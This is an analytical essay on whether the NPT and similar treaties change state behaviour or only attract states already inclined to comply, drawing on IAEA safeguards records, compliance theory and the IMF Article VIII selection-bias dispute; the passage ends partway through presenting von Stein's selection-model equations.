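# Selection effects in treaty membership: do agreements such as the NPT constrain states or screen them?

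## The NPT's membership record and the selection objection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Nearly every state belongs to it, and few members have tried to build a bomb. Supporters tend to treat the first fact as an explanation for the second. Critics answer that a state with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by promising not to build them, so members' compliance may show only which states were willing to sign. The same objection applies to any treaty that states are free to refuse.

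### What members promise and what they get

The treaty's eleven articles, reproduced on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divide members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article I, the five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

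On paper, the non-nuclear members get two main things in exchange. Article IV confirms their right to civil nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. The treaty contains no promise to defend a member that forgoes the bomb. Security guarantees, which figure in many accounts of why states stay non-nuclear, come from alliances such as NATO.

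Article III obliges each non-nuclear member to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes the procedure in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find in records, camera footage and samples. If they find an inconsistency, the state first gets a chance to explain. Serious inconsistencies, such as one involving 8 kilograms of plutonium, go to the agency's Director General, who can take them to its Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board can find the state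 in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can do little else. It can suspend technical help, but it cannot physically stop a diversion. It judges only whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, not whether the state has complied with the NPT as a whole.

Since 1997 states have also had the option of an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and a better chance of finding undeclared activities. By the IAEA's count, 144 states had a protocol in force at the end of June 2025, and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Three non-nuclear members of the NPT had yet to bring even the basic safeguards agreement into force.

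The NPT is legally easy to leave. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and say what the events were, but it needs nobody's approval. The treaty's initial term was twenty-five years, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

### Who belongs, and who has broken the rules

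Fifty-nine states signed the treaty when it opened, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The United Nations now counts 191 states parties. Some counts give 190 because they exclude North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Security Council later demanded that it retract the announcement, and North Korea's legal status under the treaty remains unclear. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, a fact sheet from a Washington advocacy group, gives both totals and lists four states that remain outside: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. The first three have nuclear weapons, or other governments believe they do. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has none.

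The number of members that have broken the rules depends on what one counts. UNIDIR reports that, by 2020, Directors General had brought breaches by eight countries to the Board. The Board found Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria non-compliant and reported them to the Security Council for action. It concluded that Romania and Libya had already taken steps to correct their breaches and reported them "for information purposes only". It did not report South Korea or Egypt. The Board's resolution on Libya used the word "non-compliance", so a count of five non-compliant states is also defensible. All eight countries together are about 4 per cent of the treaty's 186 non-nuclear members, if North Korea is counted as a member.

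The eight did very different things. South Korea's breaches included enriching milligrams of uranium in a laboratory. Iraq was perhaps a year from a test when it lost the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The essay names five members that tried to cheat by secretly working towards weapons: Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria.

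These figures are minimums, because a clean record means only that nobody has found a breach. Standard inspections exposed the breach in only two of the eight cases, North Korea's and Egypt's. Three governments confessed, and in the other three cases the first information came from outside the IAEA. For 92 states in 2024, the IAEA could vouch only for declared material, because it either had no protocol to work with or had not finished looking for undeclared activity.

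The Board's latest finding of non-compliance, in June 2026, was against Iran, which was already on the list. Iran had refused inspectors access to sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China oppose action and hold vetoes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A dispute over Iran had already deadlocked the treaty's five-yearly review conference in May, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). Iran is still counted among the treaty's 191 members, but by November its members of parliament were debating whether to leave, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

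### Inducement and pressure

Scholars usually attribute a state's decision to join the NPT and forgo nuclear weapons to inducement or pressure.

On the inducement account, joining was a bargain. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, a survey of research on why states forgo the bomb, describes the supposed terms: a state gives up its right to build nuclear weapons in return for material benefits, a promise of eventual disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states, and the same pledge of abstinence from other non-nuclear states. Allies of a nuclear power may also get protection under its arsenal, the common explanation for Japan and much of NATO. In 2008 the main nuclear exporting countries exempted India, which has the bomb and never joined, from their trade restrictions. Representatives of several fairly recent members then told Potter privately that their governments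 would have hesitated to join had they seen this coming. This is decent evidence that the bargain influenced signing, but much weaker evidence that it influenced decisions about weapons, since a government can hesitate over a treaty without wanting a bomb.

The pressure account starts with the superpowers. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised both Washington and Moscow, and a CSIS essay traces their joint work on the treaty to that shock. In a formal model that the essay treats as persuasive, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the two rivals colluding to keep their own allies from going nuclear. But superpower collusion ended with the Soviet Union, even though American pressure continued, so it does not easily explain later events. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, and the 1995 extension came more than five years after the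 Berlin Wall fell.

*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog 2025) sorts the literature into five camps that attribute joining mainly to national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, or domestic politics. Herzog thinks more research is needed to choose between them.

### The selection objection

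Explanations based on inducement and pressure both assume that the state wanted, or might have wanted, nuclear weapons. If it never did, nobody had to induce or threaten it to forgo them. An offer of reactors might still explain why its government signed the treaty, but not why it has no nuclear weapons today. If most members are like this, the two accounts explain why states signed but very little of their restraint.

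Richard Betts, an American political scientist, is the critic most closely associated with this view. In CSIS's paraphrase, Betts held that the NPT is an effect of nonproliferation, not a cause of it. This implies that no country would have sought the bomb if it had not committed to the NPT. Part of the claim's appeal is that one convincing counterexample would refute it.

The selection objection has considerable support. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose figures Potter cites, found that 36 states have had any nuclear weapons activity since the start of the nuclear age. More than 150 others have none on record, and the simplest explanation for most of them is that they never seriously considered nuclear weapons. Jacques Hymans, who studies the psychology of leaders, attributes the treaty's apparent success to the fact "that few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". He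 adds that if the treaty had been preventing proliferation, there should have been far more of it before the treaty had many members. This second argument seems weaker, because fewer countries could have built a bomb in the 1950s. Etel Solingen examined nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most decisions to stay non-nuclear came before ratification.

Potter's complaint about both authors is that they argue from a small number of cases, 13 states between them.

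Compliance is behaviour that matches a treaty's rules, whatever its cause, so even a country with no nuclear scientists complies with the NPT. A treaty constrains a state when the state's commitment to it changes how the state behaves. It screens states when those already inclined to comply join and the others stay out. Telling constraint from screening requires knowing what the same state would have done had it not joined, or had the treaty not existed, and nobody can observe this counterfactual directly. Selection bias is the error of crediting a treaty with differences that come from which states chose to join.

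A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 states, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 want them. All 80 join a treaty banning the weapons. Of the 20, four join and cheat, while 16 stay out and build openly. Fewer than 5 per cent of members then pursue weapons, against 100 per cent of non-members, even though the treaty has changed no state's behaviour. The real NPT's record, with a handful of known cheats and some armed non-members, would look much the same whether the treaty had no effect or had held back dozens of governments.

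The NPT's own rules widen the gap in proliferation between members and outsiders. Because of the 1967 cut-off, India, Israel and Pakistan could join only by disarming, so states that built a bomb later and kept it are outside the treaty almost by definition. Members can also leave before they test. CSIS correctly observes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, but North Korea is not counted as an exception because it left three years before its first test.

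Even so, the membership record does not fit the claim that the NPT only screens states. A perfect screen would have kept out Iraq, Libya and the other members that went on to pursue weapons. With 191 parties, few states remain outside the treaty, so any sorting must show up largely in when states joined. Potter cites one statistical study which found that states with safe surroundings or little nuclear capacity signed early, while those with more to lose signed late.

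Defenders of the treaty also argue that safeguards may deter some governments from ever starting a secret programme, because they make discovery more likely and discovery can bring sanctions or an attack. Membership figures cannot test this claim. A CSIS essay makes the argument but concedes that such deterrence cannot be observed, since a government deterred by inspections looks the same from outside as one that never wanted weapons. The essay still judges that the treaty has probably restrained proliferation, and Potter concludes that it appears "both to constrain and screen". Neither estimates the share of each effect.

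### Three questions that often run together

Part of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is whether members showed restraint, and another is what caused it. The record shows that most members did show restraint, as far as anyone has been able to detect, but the cause can't be inferred from that record.

Whether membership caused a state's restraint depends on how that state would have acted had it stayed out while the treaty remained in force for everyone else. Betts's challenge, in its "but for its NPT commitment" form, concerns this comparison.

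Finding out whether the treaty's existence changed behaviour everywhere, including among non-members, requires a comparison with a world that never had an NPT. CSIS shifts to this comparison when it restates the critics' case as a claim that such a world would contain the same number of proliferators. That is a much bigger claim than the one about individual commitments, and a person could accept either without the other. If the treaty made the bomb equally harder to get for members and non-members, joining would make no difference to any single state, but the treaty could still have prevented a great deal of proliferation.

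The NPT's text provides at least one way the treaty might influence non-members. Article III bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state, member or not, unless safeguards cover the material. This rule applies to supplies to India, Israel and Pakistan, and the IAEA does inspect particular facilities and items in all three countries. It is unclear how much of this is due to the NPT, because the agency already had rules for such limited safeguards in 1965. A government outside the treaty may also feel less need for a bomb if its neighbours have renounced nuclear weapons and let inspectors in. But the treaty could also have the opposite effect, because Article IV encourages members to share civil nuclear technology, which can bring a state closer to a weapon.

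People have often used old forecasts to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy said that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. But the forecasters may have been wrong about what governments wanted. According to a 1957 American intelligence estimate, Sweden was likely to produce its first nuclear weapons in about 1961. It had produced none by then, and the NPT did not open for signature until seven years later. According to Potter, Müller and Schmidt find that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities began to fall after 1960. They give some of the credit to a UN resolution that Ireland introduced in 1961, which called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. On that reading, the norm came before the NPT, and the treaty strengthened a restraint that had already begun.

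## Theory: how a treaty can screen, constrain or do both

No police force enforces treaties, yet governments seem to keep most of the promises they make in them. In the 1990s scholars argued about why. Many international lawyers took it as a sign that treaties work. A group of political scientists replied that governments mostly promise things they already intend to do. The dispute covered treaties in general, from trade to whaling, and the selection objection to the NPT is a special case of it.

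### Reasons to comply without enforcement

The best-known version of the lawyers' view is *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. They concede that nobody can measure how often states comply with international law. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to count the invasions it never launched. Chayes and Chayes therefore adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and offer three reasons for finding it plausible.

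States have three reasons to comply with treaties they have joined. The first is efficiency. Governments have little time to reconsider old decisions, so once a state has ratified a treaty, following it becomes routine, and an official who wants to break it has to win over everyone else. The second is interest. No state has to join a treaty that doesn't suit it, and negotiators adjust the text until the important parties can accept it. Years of negotiation may also change what a government thinks its interests are. The third is a sense of obligation. An example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have drawn a limited American military response, but as a breach of the treaty it would have endangered cooperation between the two countries on everything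 else.

Routine and obligation would change what a state does after it joins, so both are forms of constraint. The argument about interest mostly describes screening, because it involves states avoiding treaties they dislike or watering them down before joining. The evidence for obligation is ambiguous. Chayes and Chayes argue that the enormous care governments take over drafting would make no sense unless governments expected treaties to bind. But a government that meant to promise only what it would do anyway would draft just as carefully.

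Chayes and Chayes think a state usually breaks a treaty because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the changes take time, rather than because it decided to cheat. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries without the expertise to do so. For such problems, Chayes and Chayes recommend technical help, clearer rules and persuasion. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and, in their view, rarely the reason states comply.

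The NPT only partly fits this account. Chayes and Chayes describe its members' compliance as high, but they also report that other states have reacted severely to signs of a breach. In the 1970s American pressure ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan to build reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The treaty's good record therefore rests partly on enforcement, even though its text lists no punishments. Koremenos (2011) argues more generally that an agreement without written penalties may still have real ones, because governments sometimes leave enforcement informal on purpose.

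### Depth

A state can also obey a treaty that achieves nothing. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. Chayes and Chayes mention the case in a footnote, while their critics saw this kind of case as the main problem.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and enforcement is rare, but dispute the conclusion that enforcement is therefore unimportant. They use school orchestras as an analogy. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where schools have cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.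 But orchestras that rehearse less may choose easier music, so she cannot judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also allows for the difficulty of the pieces. Governments similarly choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to break.

The equivalent of musical difficulty is depth, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a tariff agreement, depth is the gap between the agreed tariff and the tariff that countries would otherwise have charged. Since nobody can observe what they would otherwise have charged, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend before it. They admit both estimates are crude.

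The two estimates differ greatly for the NPT. Almost all of its non-nuclear members had no bomb when they joined, so the treaty required almost no change from their situation at signing, but it required a great deal compared with the forecasts of the early 1960s. A single figure for the whole treaty also hides differences between states, since joining would require far more of India than of a state with no interest in a bomb.

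### Why deeper agreements need more enforcement

The argument linking depth to enforcement uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two countries would both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more, for a while, by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. To prevent this, each threatens to respond to cheating by raising its own tariff again for some period. The threat works only if the cheat would lose more during the retaliation than it gained by cheating.

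In Downs and colleagues' numerical example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each values a benefit in the next period at 95 per cent of the same benefit now. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts make cooperation more valuable, but the temptation to cheat grows faster, so they need longer retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the general result is that states which cannot or will not punish each other have to settle for shallow agreements, and then comply with them almost perfectly. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, likewise describes cautious states negotiating treaties that mostly enshrine the status quo, which keeps violations rare.

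The penalty has to match what the cheating state would gain, which may be quite different from the harm to others. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of a pollution treaty, where deterring a breach that would save a country 20 million dollars takes a larger penalty than deterring one that would save it 2 million. Some agreements, such as rules for bank transfers between countries or for emergencies at sea, need no penalty because nobody gains by breaking them alone. The NPT is like these agreements for states that don't want a bomb, but it is much closer to the tariff case for states that do.

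Much of the evidence comes from arms control. The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. The second agreement, SALT II, let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent. Total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles it permitted on bombers, could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. These limits closely matched what both governments had already planned, so their compliance was very weak evidence that the agreements constrained them.

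Three later treaties are harder for the theory to explain. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe made dramatic reductions, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent. None of them had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues respond that the treaties may be shallower than they look, because the baseline is the behaviour of a Soviet system that was disappearing. They say nobody would measure NATO's effect on Germany by comparing Germany's behaviour in wartime with its behaviour afterwards. The warning about baselines is fair, but the INF Treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. If a change in preferences can explain away every deep treaty that lacks enforcement, it is hard to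 see what evidence would count against the theory.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty between the great powers is better evidence, because it was ambitious and states cheated on it. Two American aircraft carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Ambiguous wording explains some of the disputes over the treaty, but not why governments understated the size of their ships.

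The trade examples also support the argument. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once in the agreement's history. In the 1990s governments agreed on much deeper trade commitments and created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the winner of a dispute can retaliate unless the members unanimously reject it. Downs and colleagues doubt that the deeper commitments would have been possible without this change. In a set of environmental agreements, Downs later found a strong correlation (0.74) between depth and the extent of enforcement. But selection may affect this result too, because governments choose both the rules and the penalties, and states that already intend to comply can accept harsh penalties with little risk of incurring them. The correlation is therefore good evidence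 that deep treaties tend to come with enforcement, but weaker evidence that enforcement makes their members comply.

Both camps claim the rules against oil pollution from tankers as a success. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and captains ignored them. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that inspectors could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are complementary, because a port has to know which ships to detain. Similarly, IAEA inspectors can detect a diversion of nuclear material, but a government has less reason to fear detection if it expects no reaction.

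### Costs of joining and costs of cheating

The work on depth explains why members may comply with a treaty that barely constrains them, but it is less useful for explaining how a treaty sorts states. For that, scholars have borrowed a distinction from research on international crises. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, asks how leaders can convince foreign governments that they mean what they say, when a leader who was bluffing could say the same thing. They can sink costs by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that will embarrass them at home if they back down.

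A state may face both an expense before it joins a treaty and a penalty if it later cheats. Suppose it has to close a research facility before it can ratify. When it considers cheating years later, that money is gone whether it cheats or complies, so the expense has no direct effect on the decision. The expense can only screen states, by discouraging those that expect little from membership from joining. The penalty can constrain members because it applies only to those that cheat, so it may change the decision of a state that is tempted to.

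In practice, screening and constraining overlap. Penalties for cheating also screen, because a government that plans to build a bomb will foresee them and may refuse to join. A single action can also combine an immediate burden with an effect on later choices. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money immediately but also improves the chance of winning a war, which makes backing down less attractive. In his model, unlike models in which an action has only one of these effects, a state can sometimes bluff successfully. Safeguards similarly combine the two, since admitting inspectors is a nuisance from the first day and makes later cheating riskier.

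Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction directly to membership. In her model, a state decides whether to join an institution, a partner decides whether to cooperate with it, and the state then keeps or breaks its word. States are either reliable or unreliable, and the partner cannot tell which. Reliable states gain more from cooperation, but even they would break their word if no institution existed to punish them.

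Suppose, for example, that breaking a promise is worth 10 to either type of state, while cooperating is worth 6 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one. The institution imposes a punishment of 6, which reduces the value of breaking the promise to 4. A reliable state now cooperates, because 6 is more than 4, but an unreliable state still doesn't. If joining requires no sacrifice, both types join and the partner learns nothing. If it requires a sacrifice worth 5, a reliable state gains 1 by joining, while an unreliable state would lose 1 and so stays out. With a sacrifice of only 3, unreliable states would also join and then break their promises, and with a sacrifice of 7, neither type would join.

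With an entry cost of 5, the institution screens and constrains the same states. Every member is reliable, but would have broken its word without the institution. Members differ from outsiders because of selection, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that membership had no effect. The political scientists Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins have argued that screening and constraint coexist in real treaties too.

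### An illustration with 100 states

The example below is an illustration with invented numbers. It applies the same reasoning to a treaty against nuclear weapons. Let *v* be the value that a state places on having a bomb, after subtracting the cost of building it. Let *b* be the net gain from joining the treaty, such as civil nuclear technology and good standing, minus any cost of entry. Let *p* be the penalty that a member pays if it cheats. In this example *b* is 3 and *p* is 8. Each state compares four options:

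- stay out and build nothing, which is worth 0;
- stay out and build a bomb, which is worth *v*;
- join and comply, which is worth *b*, or 3;
- join and cheat, which is worth *v* + *b* − *p*, or *v* − 5.

Of 100 states, 70 are uninterested in a bomb (*v* = −5), 15 are lukewarm (*v* = 2), 10 are keen (*v* = 6) and 5 are determined (*v* = 12). The table shows what each group does with and without the treaty, and with and without outside pressure. Outside pressure here is a penalty of 4 on any non-member that builds a bomb.

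| Group | Neither | Treaty only | Pressure only | Treaty and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 uninterested | No bomb | Join and comply | No bomb | Join and comply |
| 15 lukewarm | Build | Join and comply | No bomb | Join and comply |
| 10 keen | Build | Stay out and build | Build | Join and comply |
| 5 determined | Build | Stay out and build | Build | Stay out and build |
| **States that build** | **30** | **15** | **15** | **5** |

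With neither treaty nor pressure, the 30 states that put a positive value on the bomb build one. With the treaty alone, 85 states join and comply, while 15 stay out and build. The treaty has changed the behaviour of 15 members, the lukewarm states for which the benefits of joining are worth slightly more than a bomb. The other 70 would not have built one anyway. It would therefore be wrong to credit the treaty with the compliance of all 85 members, or to infer from the complete split between members and builders that it had no effect. The lukewarm states comply only because the treaty combines benefits with a penalty for cheating. Without the penalty, they would join, receive benefits worth 3 and build anyway.

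Making entry more burdensome would make the treaty a better screen but a worse constraint. If the added burden reduced *b* by 2, to 1, the lukewarm states would stay out and build. The treaty would then have 70 members, none of which had ever wanted a bomb, so membership would be a perfect signal of peaceful intentions, but the treaty would not have changed any state's behaviour. Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime may achieve more by leaving out the states most likely to break its rules, because the remaining members can then agree on more demanding rules. That might work for tariffs, but the states left out of a treaty against nuclear weapons may be the ones that matter most.

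Nobody in the example joins in order to cheat, because the penalty of 8 is larger than the benefit of 3. Iraq and Libya were NPT members that cheated, and imperfect inspections are one possible reason. Suppose that inspectors catch only three cheats in ten in the case without outside pressure. The expected penalty is then 2.4, which is less than the benefit of joining, so the keen and determined states join too and build in secret. All 100 states are now members, and 15 of them are cheating. The treaty still restrains the 15 lukewarm states, so discovering several cheats would not show that it had failed to constrain anyone else.

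### How pressure can hide the demand for weapons

Pressure alone reduces the number of builders from 30 to 15, because a bomb is now worth 2 − 4 = −2 to a lukewarm state. When the treaty is added, the keen states join as well, because complying inside it is worth 3 to them and building outside it is worth only 2. Only the five determined states still build, and the treaty has 95 compliant members.

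Suppose that the pressure came before the treaty and a historian later opens the archives of those 95 members. The ten keen states had weapons programmes, which they gave up when they joined. The 15 lukewarm states never started one, because they saw early on that a bomb would do them more harm than good, so their records look like those of the 70 states that never wanted a bomb. The historian would conclude that 85 members had no interest in nuclear weapons, and would be wrong about 15 of them.

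Müller and Schmidt's count of more than 150 states with no recorded nuclear weapons activity could contain errors of this kind. There are probably not many, since many of those states were too poor or too safe for anyone to need to threaten them. But the errors would be concentrated among the great powers' allies and clients, which had the most to lose by defying them. Simmons (1998) similarly notes in *Compliance with International Agreements* that when agreements are between unequal states, the decision to comply may rest on a mixture of obligation and "felt coercion". Pressure also varies from state to state. In Daniel Verdier's model of the NPT, for instance, the treaty's sponsors deal with some harder cases individually.

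The example also shows why it can be impossible to divide the credit between treaty and pressure. Whichever comes first stops 15 states and the other stops ten more, because either one is enough to restrain the lukewarm states, while the keen states need both. Without its treaty commitment, a lukewarm state would still not have built a bomb as long as the pressure continued. If the pressure ended, only the treaty would hold that state back.

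### When a member changes its mind

So far each state's *v* has stayed the same, but it can rise when a rival tests a weapon, an ally becomes less dependable or the technology gets cheaper. Downs and colleagues wrote in 1996 that the nonproliferation regime was already showing signs of "fraying" as the relative cost of nuclear weapons fell. In the example with a treaty and no pressure, a rise of 2 in every state's *v* would be enough for all 15 lukewarm members to leave and build weapons. The 70 uninterested states would stay, so the treaty would keep most of its members but no longer affect any state's behaviour.

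The value of a bomb might also rise for only one state. Suppose an uninterested member's neighbour tests a weapon, and the member's *v* rises from −5 to 6. Complying is still worth 3 to the member and cheating is worth 1, so it won't cheat. But if it can leave freely, it can build a bomb outside the treaty and get 6. The large penalty for cheating then doesn't matter, because the state can legally avoid it. Chayes and Chayes note that states which use a withdrawal clause commit no breach, even if they weaken the treaty by leaving. Article X of the NPT is such a clause.

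Such a state stays in the treaty because of the treatment it expects after leaving. With the penalty of 4 on outsiders that build, leaving is worth only 2, so the state would leave only if *v* rose above 7. If the treaty had no exit, the state would comply until *v* passed 8, when cheating would become worthwhile. Habit may also help keep the state in. By Chayes and Chayes's efficiency argument, a government that regards its non-nuclear status as settled may not redo the calculation every time its neighbourhood gets more dangerous. The treaty may also have lowered *v* in the meantime, by persuading officials that a bomb is illegitimate or by reassuring them about their neighbours. The example leaves out this influence, so it may understate what a treaty can do.

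If the state whose neighbour tested a weapon had valued a bomb at 6 from the start and faced no outside pressure, it would never have joined. It joined when it gave up nothing by promising not to build one, and in the version without an exit that promise now stops it from building. However, it was a compliant member without a bomb before the test and still is, so its record has not changed.

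## Statistical corrections for selection: the dispute over IMF Article VIII

Researchers can learn about a treaty's influence from its members' records only if members are regularly tempted to break it and outsiders can see whether they do. The NPT meets neither condition well, because few members seem to have wanted a bomb and those that cheat hide it. The standard test case for separating screening from constraint is instead a monetary rule, Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which oversees the international monetary system and lends to countries in financial trouble.

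### A promise about payments

A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments on its current account, which covers imports, services, interest and similar transactions. If an importer owes a foreign supplier dollars, the authorities must let the importer buy them. Governments that run short of foreign currency often want to ration it, and some would like to reserve it for favoured industries, so the promise can quickly become inconvenient.

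Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, saw Article VIII as a good test of whether a legal promise changes behaviour. Countries accept the obligation voluntarily and cannot withdraw their acceptance. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and no direct penalty for refusing, and it rarely punishes countries that break the promise. The inducements and threats that complicate the NPT's history are therefore mostly absent. New IMF members may keep their existing restrictions for as long as they like under a transitional arrangement. By Simmons's estimate, a member had only an even chance of accepting Article VIII within 31 years of joining the IMF, so researchers have plenty of countries to compare. They call the countries that have accepted "signatories", although the countries that have not accepted are also IMF members.

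Breaches are common, and they are public because the IMF publishes data on its members' restrictions. The Dominican Republic, a signatory throughout, had restrictions in all 31 years from 1967 to 1997, while 38 signatories had a perfect record. Simmons counted every restriction by a signatory as non-compliance, even if the IMF had temporarily approved it, so the figures probably overstate the number of illegal restrictions.

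The IMF itself screens candidates, which is the drawback of the case. In a 1960 decision, reproduced in the IMF's *Article VIII and Article XIV*, its Executive Board advised members to remove their restrictions as far as possible before accepting the obligation, and to satisfy themselves that they were unlikely to need restrictions in the foreseeable future.

In the same data, von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reports restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations of signatories and 76 per cent of those of other members, a raw gap of 50 percentage points. To allow for economic differences, Simmons used logit, a standard method for estimating how several characteristics together affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The characteristics included economic growth, the balance of payments, swings in export and import prices, and the time since a country's last restriction.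 For otherwise similar countries, the estimated chance of restrictions was 87 per cent without the commitment and 69 per cent with it, a difference of 18 percentage points.

The difference peaked at 27 points two years after a country's last restriction, fell to about 2 points after five years and then virtually disappeared. Simmons attributes this to reputation. A government that accepts Article VIII has more to lose if it disappoints investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere. That would matter most in the first years after it lifts restrictions, when the economy may still be unstable and officials still have the means to bring controls back. In a footnote, Simmons acknowledges that accepting was itself a choice and that the estimates do not correct for this. One reason she gives is that a reviewer suggested the economic variables probably took care of the problem.

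### Restrictions before signing

As von Stein objected, economic variables cannot capture everything that matters. A finance minister who believes in open markets may both lift restrictions and accept Article VIII. If nobody has measured the minister's beliefs, estimates from a method such as logit will include their effect in the apparent effect of Article VIII.

The timing of countries' reforms supports this objection. Von Stein reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. The share of countries with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before they signed, dropping from 70 to 31 per cent. With economic conditions held constant, countries that would sign within four years behaved just like countries that had already signed. Restrictions were rarest in the year of signing and became somewhat more common about two years later.

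These figures have two possible explanations. Governments may have signed because they had already lifted their restrictions, which would be selection. Or they may have lifted them because they planned to sign and wanted to start with a good record. This is called anticipatory compliance, and it would be an effect of the treaty even though it came before the signature.

Von Stein considered anticipatory compliance and gave four reasons for doubting it:

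- The IMF first presses a country to remove its restrictions and usually raises the legal commitment only afterwards, which suggests that it does not see the commitment as the main means of persuasion.
- Governments that cared about their reputation as signatories would not have relapsed after signing.
- Future signatories restricted less than countries that never signed, even when signing was more than four years away.
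- If reputation mattered, signing should still have an effect after a correction for selection, and she found little.

The point about IMF practice is fairly persuasive, but the others are weaker. Long-standing differences between the groups show that selection took place, but a country that was always likely to sign may still have hurried its reforms to do so. A relapse after signing would also be expected if governments had made a special effort to qualify. A small measured effect of signing is not good evidence against anticipatory compliance, because anticipatory compliance would shrink that effect by improving countries' records before they signed.

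### Three equations

To correct for causes that nobody has measured, von Stein built a selection model, which estimates joining and behaviour together. It adapts a method that the economist James Heckman published in the 1970s. One equation describes a country's propensity to sign (*z*), another a signatory's propensity to restrict payments (*y*ₛ), and another a non-signatory's propensity to do so (*y*ₙ):

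- joining: *z* = θ + *w*γ + μ
- signatories' behaviour: *y*ₛ = αₛ + *x*ₛβₛ + εₛ
- non-signatories' behaviour: *y*ₙ = αₙ + *x*ₙβₙ + εₙ

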